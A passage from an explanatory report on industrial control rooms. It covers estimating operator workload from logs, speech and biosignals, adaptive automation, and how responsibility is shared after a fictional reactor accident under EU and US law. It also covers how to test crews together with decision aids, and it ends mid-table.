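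The control system's own logs record alarms, acknowledgements, the screens the operator opens and the commands the operator gives, without any equipment on the operator's body. Microphones can also capture the pitch, loudness and speed of the operator's speech.

Some signs of overload are easier for a colleague to notice than for a sensor. *Behavioral Indicators* (Braarud and Pignoni, 2023) reviewed 21 reports on simulator studies with professional nuclear operators at Halden, a research centre in Norway. In demanding scenarios, crews lost their overview of the plant and became worse at acknowledging alarms. In one study, crews stayed on a single procedure step for 10 to 15 minutes. Skilled operators can also hide a heavy load by dropping less important tasks to protect the main one, so their results may look normal until they are close to their limit. Braarud and Pignoni found no accepted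 method for locating that limit and no study that tested these signs at different workload levels.

### How accurate the estimates are

The most realistic test of logs and speech also took place at Halden. In *An Investigation of Speech Features, Plant System Alarms, and Operator–System Interaction* (Braarud, Bodal and colleagues, 2020), six crews of three operators worked through 12 scenarios in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators rated their own workload every two minutes, and the researchers trained models to reproduce the ratings.

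Srinivasan, Iqbal and Srinivasan (2023), in *Fusion of Eye-Tracking and Electroencephalography (EEG) Based Metrics*, recorded ten people as they dealt with simulated disturbances in a process plant. A model that used only a single EEG electrode performed poorly, but adding eye-tracking data improved it considerably.

| Data | What the model estimated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One EEG electrode | Workload in process control tasks | 45% |
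| EEG and eye movements | Workload in process control tasks | About 69% |
| Alarms and control logs | Nuclear operators' workload ratings | 61% |
| Speech | Nuclear operators' workload ratings | 63% |
| Speech, alarms and control logs | Nuclear operators' workload ratings | 67% |
| Skin conductance, breathing and eye movements | Nuclear operators' performance | 75–83% |

Only the last row, which comes from a study that Diarra and colleagues list, concerns performance. The others estimate workload, and an operator can feel overloaded and still do everything right. The percentages cannot be used to rank the sensors, because they also depend on how many levels the model has to distinguish and how common each level is.

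Models trained for individual operators did better on average at Halden, at 72%, but their results ranged from 39% to 98%. A company that installed such models would have to check each one, because the average doesn't show which operators have a model that is nearly useless for them.

Even 67% accuracy overstates how well the Halden model could warn of overload. *Dynamic estimation of operator cognitive workload from operators’ speech and human-system-interface logs* (Braarud, 2019) gives preliminary results for 555 two-minute periods. Operators rated 34 of them as high workload, and the model classified one of those as high, 25 as medium and eight as low. A model that never reported high workload would have had almost the same accuracy.

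The researchers also split the periods at random between training and testing, so the training data probably included other periods from the same operators and scenarios as the test data. The model's accuracy with a new crew could be lower.

### Predicting correct alarm responses from plant logs

In their 2025 analysis of the formaldehyde plant experiment, Amazu and colleagues used logs to predict directly whether a participant would bring the plant under control. They gave two statistical models the number of alarms, the number acknowledged, the screens opened, the participant's reaction and response times, the scenario and the type of support.

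The Bayesian network correctly predicted success or failure in 89.5% of cases, and logistic regression did so in 86%. Always predicting success would have been right 72% of the time. The network was tested on 1,000 random splits of the data. In an average split, 23 of 82 runs ended in failure. The network flagged 18 of those and wrongly flagged three or four of the successes.

A stricter comparison predicts the outcome from the scenario alone. According to the network's estimates, most participants failed in the cooling scenario and succeeded in the other two. Predicting failure for every cooling run and success for the rest would be right about 82% of the time and catch about as many failures as the network did. The other data mainly reduced false warnings, from about ten to three or four. In a working plant, nobody labels an upset with its scenario in advance.

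The number of alarms was the network's best predictor, followed by the scenario. Acknowledgements, screens opened and response time were much weaker predictors. Reaction time was not a useful one, since an operator can start quickly and still do the wrong thing.

These results do not yet show that failure can be predicted early, because the inputs were totals for the whole run. A participant who loses control of the reactor sets off more alarms, so a high count can be a result of the failure as well as a sign that it is coming. In the cooling scenario, response time was also close to the outcome itself, because it measured how long the participant kept the temperature under control. A fairer test would use only the first five minutes of each run and would test the model on people whose runs were not used to train it.

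### What this means for a live warning

Serious overload is probably rare, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose an operator is overloaded in five of the 240 two-minute periods in an eight-hour shift, and a model detects four of them. That is far better than the Halden result, but suppose the model also wrongly flags a fifth of the other periods. The model is 80% accurate, but 47 of its 51 warnings in the shift are false.

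Whether that is acceptable depends on what the warning does. 47 false warnings do almost no harm if each one only makes the software delay a labelling question by two minutes. But if each one moves control of a valve from the operator to the software, the plant would be better off without the warnings.

In both the Halden and the formaldehyde studies, the number of alarms was among the most useful predictors from the logs. A company could therefore use a simpler rule that doesn't require estimating anyone's mental state, and call in a second operator whenever a console passes ten alarms in ten minutes. Body sensors would have to improve on that rule to justify their cost and intrusion.

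### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes the advice or takes over tasks when the operator seems overloaded, and can give work back when the load falls. Abbas and colleagues proposed such a system in 2024. It adds a hidden Markov model to the influence diagram and learning agent of their decision aid. This kind of model assumes that the operator and plant are in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, and it infers the state from a sequence of observations. From the logs x up to the previous moment, it calculates the probability of each state q at the next one:

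P(q(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1))

A simplified version with two states, coping and failing, shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose the probability that the operator is failing is 10%, and an operator who is coping has a 5% chance of starting to fail in any minute. After a minute, the probability rises to 14.5%. If the operator then leaves a critical alarm unacknowledged, which is four times as likely when they are failing, it rises to 40%. A second minute with another unacknowledged alarm raises it to 75%.

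When the model predicts failure, the proposed system offers to let the learning agent carry out the recovery. The agent acts only after the operator confirms.

Abbas and colleagues tested the hidden Markov model's predictions on recorded logs from the cooling scenario and report 95.8% accuracy in identifying participants who would fail. They describe no separate test data, and they show the advance warning in sample plots but give no average lead time. By the Bayesian network's estimate, about two-thirds of participants in these groups failed that scenario, so always predicting failure would be right about that often. Abbas and colleagues did not test the takeover, and no participant worked with a system that adapted to their state.

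The reported settings also appear to specify a left-to-right model, whose state can move forward but never back. Such a model cannot represent an operator who falls behind and then recovers, so it would be poorly suited to deciding when the software should return control.

### Switching control at the worst moment

An overloaded operator is likely to struggle with a change in who controls what. On the 12-minute reactor with a one-click valve, the operator finishes diagnosing at the seventh minute, one minute before the point of no return. If the software takes over at the sixth minute and the operator needs two minutes to work out what it is doing, the operator no longer has that spare minute.

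Asking the operator for confirmation avoids surprising them, but an overloaded operator may not answer. If a hazard requires immediate action, the plant's condition should trigger automatic protection, whatever the operator's state.

Evidence from other fields supports caution. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people remotely controlled a two-armed robot. In the first task, their average mental workload was 4.3 without assistance, 5.9 with ordinary assistance and 6.2 with assistance that adapted to their emotional state. The paper attributes temporary friction to shifts in control that users do not notice. However, adaptive assistance produced fewer negative feelings than ordinary assistance in that task.

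Control can also switch back and forth. The software takes over, the operator's workload falls, the software returns control, and the workload rises again. A deadband like the one for alarms can reduce this switching. For example, the software might offer help when the estimated chance of failure passes 80%, and offer to return control only after that estimate has stayed below 40% for ten minutes and the operator has seen a summary of the plant's state.

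It is safer to adapt the information first. When the load seems high, the software can postpone routine messages, shorten its advice to one line or alert a colleague. *Sustainability Through Cognition Aware Safety Systems* (Mangler, Diwold and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned factory system that would guide workers or adjust machines before a safety stop becomes necessary, but would leave the certified safety functions unchanged. A workload estimate should likewise never delay or disable a plant's safety instrumented system.

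### Surveillance, discipline and gaming

Operators have good reasons to object to these measurements. Heart rate records can reveal illness, and microphones used to detect stress also record private conversations. Amazu and colleagues chose logs partly because operators may find eye trackers and EEG caps too intrusive for daily work. But logs can also be used to track a named person minute by minute throughout a shift.

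Abbas and colleagues raise the ethics of showing an operator's state to supervisors but leave the question open. A supervisor who sees "overloaded" next to the same name each week may conclude that the operator is weak, when the cause is a badly designed console. The data could also help operators, because a record of overload might show after an accident that nobody could have handled the alarms.

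Operators who expect managers to use the data against them will change the behaviour that the system measures. They can acknowledge alarms without reading them, open extra screens to look attentive, or speak less. A model trained on honest behaviour then becomes less accurate, and operators lose useful habits such as talking through a diagnosis.

A promise not to use the data for discipline helps, but a court or an accident investigator may still demand any record that exists. It is safer to calculate the estimate at the console, show it to the operator first and delete the raw signals within minutes. The company can keep totals for each console to find out where the work is too heavy. Deleting the raw signals makes it harder to check the model's accuracy later, so validation should be done in a simulator with volunteers.

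### The EU rule on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except those intended for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include physiological signals and characteristic behaviour such as how a person types. Whether the ban covers a measurement therefore depends on both the signal and what the software infers from it.

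| Measurement and purpose | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, brain activity, face or voice, to infer anxiety or frustration | Banned at work unless the safety or medical exception applies |
| Typing rhythm, to infer the same emotions | Banned at work unless the exception applies |
| Eye movements or heart rate, to detect fatigue | Outside the ban, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
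| Eye movements or brain activity, to estimate workload or attention | Unclear |
| Alarm counts and commands, to predict a missed response | Outside the ban, because the software infers no emotion from biometric data |

The Act's examples of emotions, such as anger and excitement, do not include workload. But the guidelines list a system that infers students' interest and attention as a banned use in education, so a company cannot assume that calling its output "attention" avoids the rule.

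The guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, and they rule out general monitoring of stress at work. A system that detects an operator's panic to prevent an explosion could qualify if it is necessary and proportionate, but using it to rank staff or protect production would not. Measurements outside the ban can still bring other duties under the Act, and logs tied to a named operator remain personal data under EU privacy law.

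## Deciding who is responsible

Even if workload records show that an operator was not to blame for an accident, they do not show who is responsible, because several people usually contributed to it and "responsible" has more than one meaning.

A fictional case illustrates the problem. At the slower reactor, where a loss of cooling takes an hour to become dangerous, a field worker reports one night that the cooling pump sounds rough. The flow meter has stuck at its normal value, so the assessment model's output stays at "high safety". The pump's vibration has risen to a level that would have triggered a warning before March, when an engineer raised the model's threshold to reduce false alarms. The operator doubts the model and phones the shift manager, who has a late order to fill and wants the plant to run as long as the model shows no danger. The operator keeps it running. The pump then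 fails, and a seal bursts and burns the field worker before the automatic shutdown has cooled the vessel.

### Kinds of responsibility

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job, such as keeping a reactor within its limits. Causal responsibility is what a person's actions contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. Moral responsibility concerns whether the person deserves blame.

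At the reactor, at least five parties had causal responsibility:

| Party | Contribution | Limit on what they knew or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Left the plant running | Needed the manager's consent to shut down |
| Shift manager | Refused the shutdown | Did not know that the meter had stuck before |
| Process engineer | Raised the warning threshold | Had instructions only to reduce false alarms |
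| Maintenance planner | Postponed replacing the meter | Did not know that the model relied on it |
| Model's supplier | Included no check for a stuck meter | Never saw the plant's repair records |

People who contribute to harm usually deserve moral blame only if they knew or should have known about the danger and could have done something about it. The manager probably deserves the most blame, because they had been told of the operator's doubt and could have stopped the plant. The maintenance planner's decision contributed just as much to the injury, but it looked harmless at the time.

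The case also shows the difference between authority, the power to make a decision, and accountability, the duty to explain it and accept its consequences. Douer and Meyer describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person has a duty but lacks the power to carry it out. The operator was in this bind because they were accountable for safe operation but had no authority to stop the plant.

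### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, public blame often falls on whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and the technology is protected.

Elish's industrial example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and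 money.

Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this type of aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails to regain control, only the pilot is considered to have failed.

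Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time these accidents became public, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain.

Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so the cases cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. The article is about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability. One of its cases later went to court. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver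 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking away from the road, so some blame was fair, but she was the only one to face criminal punishment for a failure that also involved the software and the company's choices.

An accident report on the reactor that gave "operator failed to shut down" as the cause would create a moral crumple zone. Elish's argument would be a weaker defense of an operator who had full authority to stop the plant, heard the pump and ignored it.

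### When nobody seems to be in control

Some philosophers worry about the opposite problem, in which nobody can fairly take the blame. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), he meant situations in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. The idea fits models that learn from data, because no programmer wrote the rule that failed. The paper also reports little agreement on either of two main responses, which are to make the machine's decisions explainable and to keep people in control of it.

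The responsibility gap at the reactor is smaller than it first appears. Nobody chose the model's wrong output, but the flow meter had stuck before, so a competent team would have tested the model with a stuck meter. A true gap would require an error that reasonable testing could not have found, such as one caused by a harmful pattern the model had learned from thousands of correct labels. Blaming anyone for that would be unfair, but the injured worker could still receive compensation through strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that strict liability needs only a fairly simple form of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

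They propose preventing the gap through design. The debate on autonomous weapons produced the principle that people must keep "meaningful human control", which they turn into two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Being present in the loop is not enough, because a person may lack the information, options or mental capacity to influence what matters.

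The reactor fails the tracking condition because the model couldn't take the field worker's report into account, and because its threshold was set more to reduce interruptions than to keep the plant safe. Tracing is also weak, because the operator who understood the danger couldn't stop the plant, and the manager who could stop it didn't understand the model's limits.

The two conditions leave a lot to judgment, such as how much understanding is enough. *Meaningful human control* (2021) makes them more practical by deriving four properties that designers can build into a system. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A company can check this before an accident by listing the people it would hold accountable and asking what each could change.

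In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) adapt the idea to industry. They define it as people's ability to control the whole system, including its technology and organisation, well enough to avoid accidents, given human limits. They argue that companies should not blame operators who had poor equipment or training, or who had less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation. These times are rules of thumb, based partly on alarm guidance and on the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River, when the pilots took two minutes to decide what to do. The reactor's operator had much longer, so could not easily blame a lack of time, though a lack of authority would be a good excuse.

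### What the company cannot delegate

Another position is that the company stays answerable whatever it delegates to operators, suppliers or software. Johnsen and Park describe a version of this in Norwegian law, where oil companies have a "see-to" duty to make sure that work they contract out is safe. Similarly, under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers in general remain responsible even if they hire outside experts or give workers safety duties of their own.

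This position fits the reactor well. The company chose the model, the staffing and the delivery date, and it profited from keeping the plant running. It can also insure itself and compensate an injured worker, which an operator usually cannot.

The company should answer to the outside world for the whole arrangement, but it should also hold individuals accountable internally for decisions they had the power to make. If the company simply pays for every accident, the manager who refused the shutdown may face no questions, and the engineer who set the threshold may never learn that it mattered.

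### Measuring the operator's contribution

Douer and Meyer offer a way to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is 0 if the operator always does the same thing and 1 if the operator is equally likely to do either of two things. Let X be the operator's action and Y the machine's output. If the operator's action decides the outcome, the operator's share of responsibility is

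R = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the machine's output is known, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the action and the output together. The general version of the formula applies to the action finally carried out, and accounts for all of the machine's measurements, analysis results and choices of action.

Suppose the machine recommends "stop" and "continue" equally often, and the operator follows each recommendation 95% of the time. H(X) is then 1, and

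H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. It would be 0 if the operator always followed the machine.

Readers who look up the formula should check its numerator, which an online copy of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives as H(X,Y) − H(X), evidently a misprint. In the example above, both versions give 0.29 because H(X) and H(Y) are equal. But suppose the machine recommends stopping in 1% of cases, and the operator stops in a fifth of those and never otherwise. The correct formula then gives 0.35, while the misprinted one gives 3.2, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

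Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a fictional weapon system in which a person has the final say on every target. If the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share fell below 20%. If the machine was more than three times as good, the person's share was close to zero. In two laboratory experiments reported in 2019, the predicted shares correlated strongly with how much people actually contributed and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine, because they overrode it too often and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

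These results support the warning that a person with an approval button may contribute very little. If the company still holds that person accountable, the button does more to protect the company from blame than to keep the plant safe.

However, the measure doesn't distinguish good judgment from random choices. An operator who checks every reading and agrees with the machine 95% of the time gets 0.29, and so does one who checks nothing and rejects 5% of its recommendations at random. An operator who decides by coin toss gets the maximum score of 1, while one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets 0. The measure also leaves out time, so it can give the same score to approval and veto, which have opposite results when an operator doesn't respond.

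It is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot be used to divide the blame for one accident. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an earlier measure, 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other circumstances that would have to change for the person's choice to make a difference. Suppose shutting down the reactor takes two keys, and neither the operator nor the manager turns one. The operator's key would have mattered only if the manager had also turned theirs, so N is 1 and the operator scores 1/2. If the operator could have shut the plant down alone, N is 0 and the score is 1.

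Giving operators the authority to stop the plant increases both their control and their causal responsibility. A company that grants this authority but punishes operators for using it leaves them more exposed to blame than they were without it.

### European Union law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

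These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Revised product liability rules | Products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act oversight duties for uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
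| AI Act oversight duties for AI in products listed in Annex I, Section A | August 2, 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | By August 2, 2028 |

Annex III includes critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. This category covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Annex III does not list ordinary chemical plants. The reactor's model would be high-risk mainly if it were a safety component of an Annex I product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an independent assessment before sale.

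The July 2026 regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and components whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely to assist users or improve performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the rules by selling a safety model as an "operator assistant". The injury at the reactor weakens any argument by the supplier that a model that only gives advice can fail without endangering anyone because the automatic shutdown remains.

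Systems already on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. If engineers retrain a model regularly, someone will have to decide when retraining counts as a significant design change.

Even where Article 14 applies, it would not have solved the operator's problem. It requires a way to stop the AI system, but switching off a model that only gives advice leaves the reactor running. Article 26 likewise requires authority to oversee the AI, which may not include authority to shut down the plant.

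The European Union has separate rules for machinery, including pumps and compressors. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and places its main duties on manufacturers. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. Since July 2026, Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

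The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer may have to compensate a person injured by a defect even if it was not at fault. If the directive covered the reactor's model, the burned worker could claim against the supplier. The supplier could not reduce the claim by arguing that the operator had failed to shut down the reactor, but it could try to recover some of the money from the company. A company that develops a model for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

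The worker would normally have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can order the supplier to disclose evidence and, in some difficult cases, presume a defect. The directive does not cover damage to the plant itself, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

### United States law

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14 for plant software, and the joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 is voluntary. The main duty comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and to follow specific safety standards. Employees must also follow the rules that apply to them, but the act sets no fines for those who don't.

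An employer cannot pass this duty to a model or its supplier. The company running the reactor knew that a loss of cooling was dangerous and that the flow meter had stuck before, so it would struggle to argue that nobody had recognised the hazard. In most states the injured worker would receive workers' compensation without proving fault, and in return could not usually sue the employer for negligence. The worker might still have a claim against the model's supplier.

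A federal standard on process safety management applies to plants with large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. These plants' written procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is required and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. If the reactor falls under this standard, a procedure that sends the operator to a manager who has a late order to fill is hard to defend. California's 2017 rules for refineries are more explicit and give the operator in charge of a unit the authority to shut it down because of a process safety hazard.

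The OSH Act also forbids employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns, but a worker generally has only 30 days to file a complaint about retaliation. Protection for refusing dangerous work is narrower. The worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative, and lack the time to get the danger corrected through normal channels. An operator who shuts down a plant from a safe control room to protect someone else cannot count on this protection, so the company's own rules have to provide it.

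### Authority to stop the plant

A clear rule for the reactor could read: "The operator may shut down the unit at any time if they cannot confirm that it is safe. They do not need permission, and a 'high safety' output is not a reason to wait." The rule should also require that someone who is not responsible for that day's production agree to any restart. Otherwise, the shift manager could reverse the operator's decision within minutes.

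The rule should not require the operator to be certain. On the earlier figures, where a needless shutdown costs $0.2 million and an accident $20 million, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above about 1%. Suppose operators stop the plant 20 times, each time when the chance of an accident is 5%. On average, 19 of the shutdowns will be needless and cost $3.8 million in total, and one will prevent a $20 million accident. A manager who judged each shutdown by its outcome would criticise the operators for 19 of them, even though the policy saved the company money.

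The company should therefore judge a shutdown by what the operator knew at the time. The definition of "just culture" in European aviation law is a useful model, and Johnsen and Park recommend it for other industries. It protects staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. The rule should protect operators who stop the plant in good faith and turn out to be wrong, as well as those who ask for help and don't get it.

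Production pressure can keep people from following a well-written rule. If the cost of a shutdown comes out of the shift's bonus, colleagues will discourage it even if no manager does. The company can charge the cost to a central budget and have someone outside the production department review the decision. It should also review cases in which an operator expressed doubt and the plant kept running, because otherwise these will be noticed only after an accident. Every shift should hear the outcome of the review. At Toledo, the night shift apparently got no guidance from the meeting about a shutdown.

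A year without operator-initiated shutdowns may mean that nothing went wrong or that no operator dared to use the authority to stop the system. Managers can tell which only by checking the doubts that operators reported. If operators reported many doubts but never stopped the system, their written authority may serve mainly to shift blame onto them.

### Records and named owners

After the reactor accident, the company would need to know what the operator saw as well as what the model calculated. A decision record should contain the model's version and output, the threshold in force, the readings on the screen, and the operator's response. It should also show whom the operator told, what that person answered, and when.

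An operator has no time to fill in a form during an upset. A button marked "I doubt this" could save the screens and readings, and the operator could add a reason afterward. A call to the manager could open the same record on the manager's screen and prompt for a decision, so that any refusal would be recorded under the manager's name.

Such a record can also harm the operator. If the plant kept running, a prosecutor could use the written doubt as evidence that the operator knew about the danger. Unless the same record includes the manager's answer, the operator who honestly reported the doubt could appear to be the most at fault. The company needs to keep these records much longer than the six months that the AI Act requires for logs. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who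 is liable, and in most cases the manufacturer's liability ends only after ten years.

Decisions made long before the accident need owners too:

| Decision | Suitable owner | Power the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning threshold | Process safety manager | Reject a change that production managers want |
| Model update | Named engineer | Return to the previous version immediately |
| Running with a faulty sensor | Plant manager | Stop production until the sensor is repaired |
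| Immediate shutdown | Operator on duty | Act without permission |

Each owner should be a named person with a named deputy, because a committee can approve a threshold without anyone feeling responsible for checking its effects. Under this arrangement, when the engineer at the reactor raised the threshold in March, the process safety manager would have had to sign a short note stating which dangers the model might now miss. The note should also have gone to the operators, who had no other way to know that a vibration level that once triggered a warning no longer did.

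These rules are hardest to follow when the operator turns out to be wrong. Suppose the operator shuts down the reactor that night, and mechanics find that the rough noise came from a loose cover. The shutdown has delayed the order and cost $200,000. The reviewer should ask whether a competent operator could reasonably have doubted the model, given the field worker's report and a flow reading that had not changed for hours. If so, the company should record the shutdown as a correct decision, replace the flow meter, and tell the other shifts that it supported the operator.

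## Testing operator and machine together

A company can give every decision an owner and still not know whether the operator and the model will prevent an accident. High accuracy on recorded data does not settle this. Suppose a model detects 95% of the cooling failures in a plant's records. In the control room, the operator notices 90% of its warnings, believes 80% of those, and responds correctly and in time to 90% of the ones believed:

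0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

The model's warnings therefore lead to a timely response in only 62% of cooling failures. Raising its detection rate to 99% would add less than three percentage points, while persuading the operator to believe 95% of the warnings would add more than 11.

The recorded data also come from before operators had the model. If operators used to catch 70% of cooling failures themselves and now wait for a warning before looking at the trends, the plant has become less safe despite the model's 95% detection rate.

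Even correct advice may not produce the intended behaviour. In the cooling scenario at the simulated formaldehyde plant, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm. Amazu and colleagues observed that every participant also dealt with other alarms, which only a test with people could have revealed.

### Choosing the scenarios

The *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) sets out in detail how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews companies' tests of people and equipment as one system. It dates from 2012, but the NRC's latest guidelines on control room displays (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still refer to it for detailed procedures. The company first checks that the screens contain everything the operators' tasks require and follow accepted design rules. Crews then run the complete design in a simulator, a step the NRC calls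 integrated system validation.

No company can test every situation, so it has to test a sample. Under the NRC's criteria, the sample includes normal operation, accidents, failed sensors and displays, and quiet periods that end in a burst of signals. It also includes faults that no procedure fully covers. In one example, a steam generator tube leaks after the radiation monitors that would normally detect it have failed. The crew has to work out the cause from slight changes in pressure and level that could have other explanations. The NRC warns against relying too heavily on textbook accidents or scenarios that are easy to run.

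For a decision aid, the company should vary the advice as well as the plant's condition. A set for the fictional reactor could look like this:

| Plant | Decision aid | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump fails | Recommends cutting the feed | Whether good advice speeds up the response |
| Cooling pump fails | Gives no warning | Whether the crew still notices the failure |
| Cooling pump fails | Blames the flow meter and recommends carrying on | Whether the crew rejects wrong advice |
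| Nothing is wrong | Recommends a shutdown | Whether the crew avoids a needless shutdown |
| Nothing is wrong | Gives no warning | Whether routine work goes well |

The dispute over the nuclear relief valve experiment arose partly because the procedure system never gave wrong advice. Tests should include wrong advice, but in only one scenario per crew, because crews expect trouble after a first failure. The position of that scenario in the sequence should vary between crews. Other crews should run the same plant faults without the aid, to show whether it improves on what the plant already has.

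Testers also have to play the people outside the control room. If an operator asks a field worker to listen to the pump, the tester should give every crew the same scripted answer. Otherwise, one crew may succeed because it got a better clue.

### Recruiting crews

The NRC expects participants to be licensed operators with a range of ages and experience, not instructors or engineers. It excludes people who work for the design organisation or took part in earlier trials, as well as crews chosen because they perform well. Participants should get the same training as the plant's staff and practise until their performance stops improving, but not rehearse the test scenarios. The people who run the test may work for the same company as the designers but must never have belonged to the design team.

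Because operators are hard to recruit, the NRC has also studied how well students can stand in for them. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 former operators on the same type of simulator and found no significant difference in overall workload. The similarity partly reflects the design, because the researchers had simplified the controls and the procedure to give novices a workload like an expert's. With groups of this size, the comparison also had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

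The former operators were not a perfect substitute for working crews either. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) tested 48 of them in pairs, with an experimenter as the supervisor. This setup made sessions easier to compare but left out much of how a real crew reaches a decision. Hughes and colleagues conclude that results from digital simulators apply to traditional control panels only "conditionally".

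A newer experiment tested how novices respond to automation that is sometimes wrong. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 31 novices work through a 45-step emergency procedure in which the automation made six incorrect recommendations. The novices approved about 94% of its recommendations when they had to check a single reading or control, but only about 47% when they had to watch an instrument for changes.

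These averages suggest opposite errors in the two tasks. In the checking task, 15 of the 17 recommendations (88%) were right. The novices approved 94%, so they must have accepted at least about half of the wrong ones. In the watching task, three of the four recommendations were right, but the novices approved 47%, so they must have rejected at least a third of the right ones. Watkins and colleagues report no general tendency toward over-reliance, but too much reliance in one task and too little in another can cancel out in a general figure.

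The novices were also only about 60% accurate at a second task, watching a separate group of gauges, even though they rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100. A low workload rating therefore did not mean they had attention to spare for the gauges.

Students are useful for finding confusing screens and for comparing simple tasks with written steps. They cannot show how an operator with 20 years' experience responds to advice that contradicts a familiar pattern, and Watkins and colleagues caution that their findings on trust may not apply to experienced operators. A company can use students to improve the design, but should have its own operators take the final test.

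The simulator can affect the results too. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 7*, found that a touchscreen copy of a control room had the same usability problems as the physical panels, only worse, and took more effort to use. Their usability survey had just six respondents. Even so, if a valve stays open in the simulator, the tester has to know whether the operator made the wrong decision or the screen failed to register a touch.

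### Setting the pass criteria

The company should decide what counts as success before testing the first crew. The NRC separates pass/fail measures, which determine whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain why crews did well or badly. Each measure needs a criterion based on something specific, such as an engineering limit or the performance of the existing control room.

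For the slower reactor, where the crew has up to an hour, the company might choose these:

| Measure | Criterion | Use |
|---|---|---|
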